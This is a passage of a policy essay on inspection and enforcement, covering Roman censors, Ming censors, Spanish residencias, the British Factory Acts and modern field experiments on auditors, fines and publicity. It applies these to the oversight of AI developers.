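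In the same speech, Cicero recalls how Scipio Aemilianus, reviewing the knights as censor, announced that he knew one of them had committed perjury. Scipio offered to testify if anyone would prosecute. Nobody did, and he let the man keep his horse. Scipio could have acted on his own knowledge, but he wanted somebody else to make the accusation.

A colleague's veto is quick and costs almost nothing, but it works only if the two inspectors judge the case on its merits rather than act on a personal quarrel. According to Livy, the censors of 204 BC were old enemies, and each ordered the other to give up his horse. A wrongly disgraced man who failed to persuade the second censor might also have to wait five years for the next pair.

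### Ming China and Spanish America

Charles Hucker's *The Censorial System of Ming China* (1966) describes inspectors who had wide access despite their low rank. The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) had about 110 investigating censors, who held the seventh of nine official grades. They toured the provinces, checking records, visiting prisons and hearing complaints against men who were usually far senior to them. They decided small matters on the spot and referred large ones to the throne. A censor could also write directly to the emperor to accuse a minister, without asking the heads of his own agency. Low rank may have helped, because a junior official had less to lose and could make his name by exposing someone powerful.

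The Ming censors' weakness was that they depended on the emperor to act on any important report. In 1624 Yang Lian, a senior censor, sent the emperor a list of twenty-four crimes by the eunuch Wei Zhongxian, who by then controlled much of the court. The emperor took Wei's side, and Yang died in prison the following year after torture.

The Spanish crown controlled its officials in America partly through the residencia, in which a judge reviewed an official's conduct at the end of his term. The judge, who was often the official's successor, announced the hearing in public, questioned witnesses in private and took complaints from anyone. The official had to stay nearby until it ended. Before taking office, he had provided sureties, people who promised to pay if he could not, which dealt with the "judgement proof" problem. The judge could fine him or ban him from office, and the official could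 appeal to the Council of the Indies in Spain, or to a regional court in lesser cases.

The visita could begin at any time and cover a whole institution. The visitor drew up charges and kept the witnesses' names from the accused, but the Council gave the judgment. Surprise and secrecy made it harder to hide evidence or frighten witnesses, but also harder for an innocent official to answer the charges. The residencia gave the official a fairer chance to reply, but he knew years ahead when it would come, so he could settle with likely complainants first. His successor, who judged him, had reason to blame him for existing problems, but also reason to be lenient, since that might encourage the next judge to do the same.

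Cases also moved very slowly when an ocean separated the inspector from the court of appeal. Luis Ponce de León opened a residencia of Hernán Cortés in Mexico in 1526 and died within weeks. A new court resumed it in 1529, but the Council had still not given a final judgment when Cortés died in 1547. Cortés had lost the governorship when the inquiry opened and never recovered it, so his temporary removal became permanent without a final judgment.

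### The Factory Act of 1833

Britain's first factory law, passed in 1802 to protect apprentices in textile mills, relied on unpaid visitors, but few people used the wide access it gave them. Magistrates had to appoint two visitors a year with no connection to the mills, who could enter at any time and report in writing. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, a House of Lords committee documented in 1819 that appointments had tailed off, the remaining visitors rarely reported, and more and more owners failed to register their mills.

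In the *Factories Act 1833*, Parliament tried again with four salaried inspectors, whom the king appointed and could dismiss at will. They enforced limits on the working hours of children and young people in textile mills, and they had powers that today's British safety inspectors lack. They could enter a mill at any hour while it was running, question anyone under oath, and imprison witnesses for up to two months if they refused to answer. They could also make rules that bound every mill owner and try offenders themselves. The standard form for collecting a fine included wording for cases where an inspector had convicted someone on what he had seen himself. The Act allowed no appeal except in forgery cases.

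The penalties were much weaker than the powers. An employer's fine ran from £1 to £20, and the inspector or magistrate could go below £1, or drop the charge, if the offence was neither wilful nor grossly negligent. Only one penalty a day applied to each type of offence, so an owner who overworked fifty children on a Monday risked the same £20 as one who overworked a single child. This is the failure of marginal deterrence that Heyes describes. The fine for obstructing an inspector was at most £10, so an owner with two types of offence to hide could face £40 if the inspector got in but only £10 for keeping him out. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by setting the same maximum fine for obstruction as for the offences it might conceal.

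Two other provisions made enforcement harder. If an employee had broken the law without the owner's knowledge, the inspector could summon the employee and convict him in the owner's place. The superintendents who assisted the inspectors could enter a mill's schoolroom and office, but no part used for manufacturing, where most of the overwork took place.

The inspectors' independence was also shaky. Cawood (2020) explains in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* that they had to pay for travel out of their £1,000 salaries and routinely stayed and dined with mill owners. The authorities found one of their superintendents, Daniel Webster, guilty of taking money from mill owners, and another appears to have pocketed fines.

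The 1833 Act allowed an inspector or magistrate to give half of a penalty to whoever had brought the case. Models of collusion support this kind of reward. But Leonard Horner, the most active of the four inspectors, told his superintendents in 1837 never to take a share, and to let people know that they had no personal interest in a prosecution. He apparently thought the reward would reduce public trust more than it would increase effort.

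### Horner and the magistrates

Horner, a geologist and the son of a linen merchant, began with some sympathy for employers. In 1833 he wrote from Gloucestershire that the mill children were rosy-cheeked and well fed, and that any interference would do harm. He moved to the Lancashire district in 1836. According to Cawood, he inspected 596 mills in his first five weeks and began prosecuting 114 owners, about one for every five mills.

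His best-known early case shows how such prosecutions ended. In June 1837 he prosecuted the Ashworth firm of Bolton, although he and Henry Ashworth belonged to the same learned society and the firm was well regarded as an employer. The owners sat alongside the four magistrates in the courtroom. The magistrates dismissed three charges on technical grounds and convicted on three. They imposed the minimum fine for each offence, a total of £3 when the maximum was £60, plus 51 shillings in costs. Cawood concludes that it was cheaper to pay such fines than to stop employing the children.

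Horner prosecuted the firm again in 1840 for employing a child under thirteen, and produced a letter in which Ashworth admitted it. The magistrates agreed that he had proved the offence but acquitted the firm because the breach was not wilful or grossly negligent. They fined the child's father 20 shillings. Although nobody disputed the facts or the inspector's right of access, the firm escaped punishment because the Act let magistrates excuse a proven offence, and many Lancashire magistrates were mill owners themselves.

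Under the 1833 Act Horner could have tried these cases himself. He may have gone to the magistrates because a conviction by the man who brought the charge would have looked unfair. Lenient magistrates were therefore already a problem while the inspectors still had the power to judge. Much of the evidence against the magistrates comes from Horner, who had lost cases before them. But in 1840 a parliamentary committee also criticised the Lancashire magistrates and called for a ban on mill owners hearing factory cases.

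### What inspectors lost and gained in 1844

The *Factories Act 1844* removed the inspectors' power to act as magistrates and nearly all their power to make rules. Horner helped to prepare the Act, so it was not simply a defeat by the mill owners. There was a good argument for the change, which was that nobody could correct the mistakes of an inspector who wrote the rules, detected breaches and convicted offenders with no appeal.

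The same Act made inspectors better investigators. The superintendents, now called sub-inspectors, could enter every part of a factory. Inspectors could question workers alone, including anyone who had worked there within the previous two months, and make them sign a declaration that their answers were true. Inspectors still have this power under the 1974 Act. Anyone opening a factory had to notify the inspectors' new London office within a month. Inspectors appointed the surgeons who certified children's ages, and surgeons with a financial interest in a factory could not serve.

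Hiding a child from an inspector now counted as obstruction, but owners still did it. In 1849 a sub-inspector visited a mill at Earby and found nothing wrong. That night an anonymous tip from the workforce led him to under-age children hidden in the latrines. Cawood credits such tips with many of Horner's most spectacular successes. Horner received them because he met workers' representatives regularly, against the advice of the Home Secretary who had sponsored the 1844 Act. Even with full access to a developer's systems, an AI safety inspector may also depend on employees to learn which logs to ask for.

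A fine now required a prosecution, and magistrates controlled the outcome. Parliament raised the maximum fine to £100 for owners whose unfenced dangerous machinery injured someone, but ordinary fines stayed small. Bury magistrates had fined one firm 20 shillings in 1843. In inspectors' reports for 1863, reproduced by the National Archives, a Burnley employer paid £3 plus £1 in costs for employing two young people without surgical certificates. The inspector withdrew another summons against him because trade was bad. A Monmouthshire employer who had worked two children and two young people on a Saturday afternoon paid £1 14s in costs and no fine. Horner complained in 1849 that the magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions.

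The magistrates also disagreed about what the law meant. After 1844 some owners worked young people in relays, with shifts split over a long day, which made it very difficult to check anyone's hours. *Factory bill*, an encyclopaedia article, reports that the Bradford magistrates agreed with their inspector that relays were illegal, the Manchester magistrates disagreed with theirs, and the inspector for Scotland considered relays lawful. The Court of Exchequer settled the question in 1850, holding that the wording was too weak to forbid relays, although Parliament had meant to forbid them.

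Ministers could undermine an inspector without changing the law. In August 1849 the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, had his under-secretary write to Horner that it was "inexpedient" to prosecute owners over relays. Horner asked whether he was being told to stop, and Grey replied that he did not intend to interfere with inspectors' discretion. Horner's challenge worked because Grey was unwilling to give the order openly. Six years later an association of factory owners petitioned Grey to remove Horner. Grey refused, but reprimanded Horner for provoking them. The government could dismiss inspectors at will, and Cawood admits that it is unclear exactly why it kept Horner when a powerful industry wanted him gone.

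Publicity may be part of the reason. The inspectors reported to the Home Secretary twice a year, but anyone could read the reports, and newspapers across the country reprinted them. *The Times* had already attacked a government bill of 1836 that would have weakened the Act, and ministers abandoned the bill after it passed a Commons vote by a majority of two. Successive Home Secretaries scolded Horner for sending information to the press. A minister could still ignore a published report, as Grey sometimes did, but he could not keep it from the inspectors' supporters in Parliament.

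Both sides also used Parliament to reverse decisions that had gone against them. Palmerston, as Home Secretary, asked Horner to draft the 1853 Act that banned employing children in relays. In 1856 the owners secured an Act that overturned a ruling by the Court of Queen's Bench on the fencing of machinery. *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875* (1982) quotes the historian Henry Parris, who wrote that inspectors "played a leading role in legislation, including the development of their own powers". That influence made up for some of what they had lost in 1844, but it worked slowly, since a new law took years and a lenient magistrate could decide a case in an afternoon.

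### Did the enforcement work?

Historians have argued since the 1970s about why factory inspectors often chose persuasion over prosecution. The sociologist W. G. Carson suggested in 1979 that breaches were so common among respectable employers that inspectors could not treat all these employers as criminals. Inspectors therefore prosecuted mainly offences that looked wilful and handled the rest with warnings and persuasion. In Carson's view, breaking the factory laws became a conventional part of business that few people regarded as real crime. Peter Bartrip and Paul Fenn disagreed in 1980. They put more weight on shortages of staff and money, which made persuasion a sensible policy for a small inspectorate whatever anyone thought about employers.

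In 1984, A. E. Peacock examined Factory Act prosecutions from 1833 to 1855 and argued that inspectors were generally successful before the magistrates, who did not deserve their reputation for obstruction. Bartrip replied in *Success or failure?* (1985). Nardinelli also replied, offering an explanation for the inspectors' success in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts* (1985). In *Factory Act Prosecutions* (1985), Peacock responded by asking whether the two sides shared "a hidden consensus".

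The inspectors may well have won most of their prosecutions without enforcing the law effectively. Suppose that mill owners commit 1,000 breaches, and inspectors find 200 of them, prosecute the 40 with the best evidence and win 36. The conviction rate is 90%, but owners are fined for only 3.6% of breaches. The expected fine per breach is about 14 shillings at the 1833 maximum of £20, and about 9 pence at the £1 minimum. A hostile court can even raise the conviction rate, because inspectors stop bringing doubtful cases they expect to lose. Peacock's finding is therefore compatible with Horner's complaints and with Carson's picture of offences that mostly went unpunished.

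A low number of prosecutions is just as ambiguous. *Making The Workplace 'Safe' in Capitalism* (1988), a study of nineteenth-century Ontario, notes that inspectors there relied on persuasion and warns against treating few prosecutions as proof that owners ignored the law. Persuasion may have worked in Britain too, but a successful conversation with a mill owner leaves much less evidence than a trial.

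The best test would compare similar mills under strict and lenient inspectors, and something close to this happened in the 1830s and 1840s. While Horner was prosecuting in Lancashire, his successor in Scotland, James Stuart, preferred what he called "remonstrances" and even lobbied ministers to reduce fines that his colleagues had won. But their districts are hard to compare, because Lancashire and Scotland had different mills and magistrates, and much of the evidence on compliance comes from the inspectors themselves. A strict inspector who searches harder records more offences, so his district looks less compliant even if its mills break the law less often.

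It is also impossible to observe how Britain would have changed without factory inspectors. Nardinelli argued in 1980 that child labour in textiles was already declining before the 1833 Act, as machinery improved and families earned more. If so, fewer children would have worked in the mills by 1850 whatever the system of inspection, and it is very difficult to tell how much of the decline the inspectors caused.

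The older cases are weaker still as evidence of effects. Writers recorded a famous orator's audit, the feud between two censors and the inquiry into Hernán Cortés because the people involved were remarkable. Thousands of routine audits and residencias left only a few lines in an archive, or no record at all. A single well-documented case can still show how a particular limit operated, even if it was not typical. In 1840, for example, the magistrates at Bolton acquitted a firm whose owner had confessed in writing.

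## What field experiments show about auditors and inspections

Nobody can observe how Lancashire's mill owners would have behaved without Horner. Researchers today can better estimate the effect of a new form of inspection by randomly choosing which factories, villages or workplaces get it and comparing them with the rest.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

The experiment most relevant to hired AI evaluators took place in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, a scheme set up by the state's High Court has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years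 in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to change this market for about half of the eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Their final sample had 473 plants, 233 of them under the new system. For two years, these plants had to use an auditor the researchers chose at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per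 audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

To find out how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers had the same colleges repeat readings at some of the other plants, without warning the auditors. The results were clearest for airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported 7% of these plants over the limit, but the repeat readings showed 59% over it. The auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the repeat readings showed only 19% in that range. Most of the clustering in the auditors' reports therefore can't be explained by plants saving money by cleaning their smoke just enough to pass.

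Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly passed about 29% of readings. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. For airborne particles, auditors under the new system still placed 39% of plants just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants where the central fund paid them, so the improvement did not come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

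Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one measure of organic pollution, at plants that did not send their waste water on for further treatment, it was 203 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30, so a fifth of a standard deviation can be a large amount. This result is less certain than the one about honesty because it depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. If those readings are given less weight, the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

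The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The board's enforcement records suggest that even honest auditing gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to change, because they were rarely punished. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, compared with over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

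### What the Gujarat audits can and cannot prove

The researchers introduced random assignment, the central fund and the repeat readings together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of each. They added the accuracy bonus a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped when the bonus began. The timing suggests that the bonus had an effect, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so another change that affected only those plants in early 2010 could also explain the jump. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that re-checking works on its own. Auditors were more accurate at plants under the old system when a college had recently repeated their readings at one of those plants.

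The higher fee probably achieved little by itself. It added an average of 21,000 rupees per audit, while taking the measurements added about 26,000 to an auditor's costs. An auditor whom nobody checks could also keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If re-checks were used without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win next year's contract. Random assignment alone leaves room for bribes, as the models of collusion predict. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the whole package works, but much weaker evidence that a central fund would make AI auditors honest if nobody repeated their tests.

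The package also did nothing about plants that avoided audits altogether. Each year, about 30% of the plants under the new system filed no report, although the board could close a plant for failing to file. Some had shut down or disputed that the scheme applied to them, but others risked being closed. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges that repeated the readings might have started colluding with the auditors.

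Governments have since adopted parts of the package. In January 2015, the Gujarat board issued new audit guidelines that provide for random assignment, an end to negotiation over fees, and random checks by independent technical staff, according to *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* from the International Growth Centre, a research body that supported the study. National rules followed on 29 August 2025 (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*), and they also assign auditors at random (Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025). *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. Because the national rules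 cover every plant, they leave no group for comparison and so do not amount to a second trial.

### When more inspections help

During the audit experiment, the same economists tested whether the board could reduce pollution by sending its own inspectors more often. They doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and also allocated the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

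The main reason seems to be that the board already knew roughly which plants polluted most. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. In simulations based on the experiment, an inspection the board chose to make reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. The board's information was still poor, and the simulations suggest that better monitoring would reduce pollution further.

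In the description of their *Replication Data for The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the researchers reject weak penalties as an alternative explanation. The audit study supports this, since about a tenth of its plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before it began. But the board kept its harsh sanctions mainly for extreme violations, and random visits found few of those. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary of the research from Microeconomic Insights, also mentions "a limited set of regulatory tools" as a difficulty. A regulator that mostly chooses between sending a letter and cutting off power lacks the middle steps of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

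*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment on village road projects in East and Central Java, Indonesia. It covered 608 projects, according to the research network J-PAL. In randomly chosen villages, the government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%. Independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken counted the difference between that estimate and the official accounts as missing money. Making an audit certain cut missing spending by eight percentage points. Some money still disappeared from projects whose managers knew that auditors would come, which is consistent with Becker's account because an audit is only the first step towards a punishment.

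Olken also tried encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves, which had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalysed his experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* (2020) and found that citizen monitoring substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. They argue that people leave monitoring to official auditors when they trust the auditors to do it. If AI company employees behaved similarly, a well-publicised inspectorate might receive fewer of the tips that Horner relied on. However, the finding comes from the same villages as Olken's, so it still needs to be tested elsewhere.

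Random inspections by California's workplace safety agency also appear to have worked. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The study found no discernible effect on sales, credit ratings, employment or firms' survival. It cannot separate the effect of the visit from that of any resulting advice, order or fine. The result also depends partly on how well the researchers matched the comparison workplaces to the inspected ones.

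Random inspections helped in California but did little in Gujarat, partly because the two studies made different comparisons. The Californian study compared an inspection with no inspection, whereas the Gujarat study added visits to a system that already watched the worst plants closely. Many employers may also be willing to fix a dangerous machine once someone points it out, while a factory owner already knows that pollution controls cost money. Choosing where to inspect seems to matter a great deal even in the United States. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a 2017 conference paper, estimated that the federal safety agency could prevent 66% more injuries at the workplaces it inspects by choosing those where a statistical model predicts the largest benefit. That figure comes from a simulation, not a trial of the new method.

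### What follows from a finding

Brazil's federal government has used lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit for misuse of federal money. The government can measure corruption in a town only by auditing it, so *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compared towns drawn for a second time with towns drawn for the first time. The data covered 1,949 municipalities, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*. Corruption was 8% lower in towns with a past audit, and a past audit made later legal action 20% more likely.

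An audit could deter a corrupt mayor because voters or prosecutors might punish him. Avis and colleagues estimated a model of politicians' choices to separate these effects, and concluded that most of the reduction in corruption came from consequences outside elections, such as prosecution. That conclusion is less certain than the 8% figure. The lottery decided who was audited but not which audits led to a court case, so the estimated role of the courts depends on the model's assumptions.

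Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that senior bureaucrats in the audited towns kept their jobs even after auditors had uncovered strong evidence of corruption. According to the same paper, the government protects the auditors' independence by recruiting them on merit and sending them to a town for only two weeks, partly to give local politicians little time to win them over. An embedded evaluator at an AI company stays for months, which helps them understand complicated systems but gives up the protection of a short visit.

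The table sets the five experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Who picked and paid the examiner | How likely a check was | What could follow | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | Researchers picked, a central fund paid | Yearly audit, a fifth of readings repeated | Closure or loss of utilities, mostly for extreme breaches | False passes down about 80%, pollution down 0.21 standard deviations |
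| Gujarat inspections | The state | Twice the usual rate | The same | Slightly more compliance |
| Indonesian roads | The state | Up from 4% to 100% | Public exposure, possible prosecution | Missing spending down 8 percentage points |
| Brazilian towns | The state | By lottery | Lost votes, prosecution | Later corruption down 8% |
| Californian workplaces | The state | By lottery | Orders and fines | Injuries down 9% |

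Only the Gujarat audit experiment changed who picked and paid the examiner. In the other four, the state employed the inspectors throughout, so those experiments don't show whether a company-paid inspector would have found as much. The effect sizes aren't comparable either, since an 8% fall in detected corruption is a different measure from an eight-point fall in missing money.

### Appeals and penalty caps

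None of the five experiments varied the maximum penalty or the right to appeal. The researchers worked with agencies or studied their lotteries, and an agency can usually decide whom to inspect but not change the law on fines or deny some companies an appeal in court. A legislature could do both, but it would have to justify using a lottery to decide which of two companies that committed the same offence faces the higher maximum or gets to appeal, and many constitutions would forbid this.

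Such a trial would also be slow and need a very large sample. The Gujarat audit experiment lasted two years, and a contested fine can easily take longer than that to reach a final judgment. If a regulator fined 5% of 473 plants and a third of those fined appealed, there would be about eight appeals, too few to compare two appeal procedures. A penalty cap is even harder to test, because it affects companies that are never fined, including those that comply because they fear a fine.

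An authority could randomise some decisions that the law already leaves to it. For instance, it could offer half of first-time offenders a suspended fine with frequent inspections and give the other half an ordinary fine. This would directly test Harrington's idea that a company under close scrutiny will comply to escape that scrutiny, and no company would face a penalty above the legal limit.

### Applying the results to AI developers

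A trial that compared whole AI companies would include too few of them to easily rule out chance. Suppose there are six frontier developers and an authority picks three at random for inspection. There are 20 possible selections, so even if inspections had no effect, there would be a one-in-20 chance that all three inspected companies behaved better than all three of the others. Any weaker result would be easier to attribute to chance.

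The problem is worse when harms are rare. Injuries in California and pollution in Gujarat were common enough to count, but serious AI accidents may not be. If each developer has a 5% chance of a serious accident in a given year and inspection halves it, then over five years researchers would expect 0.75 accidents among the three uninspected developers and about 0.4 among the inspected ones. The most likely result would be no accidents in either group.

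Repeating an auditor's readings is more promising, because it measures honesty directly and does not need hundreds of companies. If an auditor has checked 200 of a developer's safety claims, a second team could repeat a random 40 of those checks, the same fraction as in Gujarat. An authority could also check whether suspiciously many test scores fall just below the level at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Like a full review on appeal, both methods require a saved copy of the model and its logs. Differences between the original and repeated results would also be harder to interpret than they were for chimney gases. Auditors and re-checkers in Gujarat used the same standard procedure, whereas two honest AI evaluators might get different scores because one tried harder to bring out a dangerous ability.

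Advance notice could undermine the re-checks. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditors would come and could run their pollution controls only for that day, although they did not know when a college would repeat the readings. A developer that knew the date could likewise turn on its monitor only for the visit. Logs from the preceding months would be harder to alter, but the inspector would need access to them.

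Random assignment would need some changes to work for AI inspections. In the experiment's first year, the market had 42 audit firms that could do much the same job at any plant. Few organisations can test a frontier model properly, and each needs time to understand a particular developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work, as with complicated company accounts. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more of a reputation to protect, but that recent US history suggests this is not enough without oversight. Choosing at random among even three qualified teams would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one.

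The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that more honest audits changed the behaviour of plants that had reason to expect a severe sanction, but hardly affected those that could expect only a letter. Plant owners could judge which breaches the Gujarat board took seriously because it had a record of cutting off water and electricity. A new AI authority has no such record, so honest reports may change little until developers see how it responds to them.

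## What statistical studies show about penalties and access

Economists have mostly used the records of US agencies to study how companies learn what to expect from a regulator. But the agencies did not assign fines at random, and their records can mislead in two ways.

Inspectors go where they expect trouble. Suppose a regulator oversees 20 risky factories that break a rule half the time and 80 safe ones that break it 5% of the time. It inspects all the risky factories and 20 of the safe ones, and each inspection cuts violations by a fifth. The inspected factories then break the rule 22% of the time on average, and the others 5%. An analyst who compared only these two rates would conclude that inspections cause violations, even though each inspection reduced them.

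Agencies also tend to record violations only where they look, which is one reason Horner's district in Lancashire is hard to compare with Stuart's in Scotland.

### How one fine affects other plants

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, avoided the recording problem by studying 217 US pulp and paper mills that had to report their own water pollution every month, whether or not an inspector came. To deal with targeting, they accounted for how often regulators usually visited each mill and also used changes in how often the same regulator visited *other* mills, which should not depend on suspicions about the mill being studied. Inspections appeared to go with more violations until Shimshack and Ward made this last correction, after which they found that a mill inspected in the past year committed fewer.

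Fines had a much larger effect than inspections. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds, and other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined one. In the second year, the effect on mills in general fell to about 27%. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

Whether a regulator has fined anyone recently seems to affect violations more than the size of the fine does. Shimshack and Ward estimated that a 1% larger fine reduces the chance of a violation by 0.11%, so doubling a fine would cut violations by only about 7%. Part of this pattern comes from their formula, in which each extra dollar has less effect than the one before.

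The estimates rest on only 24 fines, compared with 423 violations. Eight of the 23 authorities imposed all the fines, which averaged $48,000. The fines may not explain the whole fall in violations, because a regulator that starts fining may be getting tougher in other ways, and a fine often follows a run of violations that might have ended anyway. Mills could also have responded to a fine by reporting less honestly, though Shimshack and Ward found that reported compliance after a fine was no different when an inspector was present. Only a little over 2% of mills committed violations in an average month, so a two-thirds fall means that roughly 1.5% of mills changed what they did.

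The result suggests that even a modest early fine from an AI authority could influence every developer it oversees. But while paper mills could learn from a neighbour's fine because they had the same kind of permit, a developer may learn much less from a rival's fine if the two have made different safety commitments.

### What happens without escalation

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies a US system that resembles Harrington's watched group. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant can be in compliance, a regular violator or a "high priority violator". High priority violators face more inspections, larger fines and deadlines for repairs, and they leave that category only after resolving every outstanding violation.

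One Texas refinery entered the category in 2011, after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open and benzene leaked out. When it had another small release the following year, the fine was twice as large as for similar releases before 2011. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control and monitoring, and returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

The working-paper version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), describes data on 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013. The averages for each quarter show how steeply enforcement rises:

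| Status of plant | Chance of inspection | Average fine |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

Plants in the highest category may simply commit worse violations, so these averages alone do not show that escalation works. The economists therefore built a model in which the owner of a violating plant decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control. Investing costs money now but makes future fines and inspections less likely. From when owners invested, the economists inferred how much owners disliked each option. For nearly all plants, owners disliked investing as much as a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000. They disliked being a high priority violator about as much as a fine of $10,900 a quarter, on top of any actual fines, perhaps because the status harmed a plant's reputation.

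They then simulated a system in which comparable plants paid the same fines whether they were regular or high priority violators, and high priority status imposed no burden of its own. If regulators collected the same total in fines, damage from pollution would be 164% higher. To keep pollution at its actual level, they would have to collect 519% more in fines. Without escalation, owners who find investment especially expensive have little reason to make it. In the working paper's simulation, 30% of plants became high priority violators, compared with 1.3% under the real system.

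The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In a simpler version of the model, where every plant has the same costs, removing escalation increases pollution damage by only 21%. The simulations also assume that owners correctly predict how regulators will treat them. They keep the higher inspection rate for violators throughout, so they test the effect of escalating penalties but not of more frequent inspections, which provide most of the incentive to comply in Harrington's model.

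In the same simulations, doubling the fines for high priority violators reduces pollution damage by less than 3%. Once penalties rise steeply with a company's record of violations, raising the highest penalties further may achieve little. An AI law could let an authority escalate penalties this way without a higher cap, as long as the authority can treat a second breach differently from a first and keep inspecting until the company has fixed the problem.

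### Publicity and inspections

In 2016, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace-safety law, and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of 8 million workplaces. From May 2009, OSHA's regional offices followed a common rule of sending a press release to local newspapers and the trade press if an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA did not tell employers about the cutoff.

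*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses the rule to compare workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff. An employer facing $39,000 in penalties should differ little from one facing $41,000, apart from the publicity. OSHA staff knew the cutoff and could have raised some penalties above it, but the paper's appendix shows that workplaces on the two sides had similar records of past inspections and violations.

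Johnson looked mainly at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres. If the original penalty was just above the cutoff, later inspections of these neighbours found 0.4 fewer violations on average. Offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.4 by 0.24 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per press release, a fall of 73%. The margin of error is wide, and the true fall could plausibly be as small as about 20%. The estimated fall was smaller, about 30%, among workplaces within 50 kilometres.

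OSHA sees violations only during inspections, so publicity could have distorted these figures by changing which workplaces were inspected. For example, if a press release frightened the most dangerous employers into fixing their machines, they would have fewer accidents and therefore fewer inspections. Johnson checked for this by looking only at inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Penalties from those inspections fell by about as much as in the full data, though the estimate was less certain.

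Johnson calculated that one press release improves compliance as much as 210 inspections. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* explains the assumptions behind this number. In the three years after a typical press release, OSHA inspects about 311 workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and violations there are 30% lower. An earlier study found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. With these rounded figures, 311 × 0.30 / 0.48 is about 194, close to the published 210.

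The comparison favours publicity, because it counts a press release's effect on neighbouring workplaces but an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected. The figure in the 2017 draft was "at least 40" (Johnson 2017), so it clearly depends a good deal on the method. Publicity made some inspections far more effective but could not replace them, because OSHA could not write a press release until an inspector had found a violation.

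Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many other things affect workplace safety to credit a press release with a fall in injuries. The cutoff largely removes this problem, since those other things should be about the same on both sides of it. He also doubted that the effect would last, but Johnson still found fewer violations two to three years later. Foulke's complaint about coverage is harder to answer, because an employer with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 penalty got no press release, and the study cannot show what publicity would have done in such cases.

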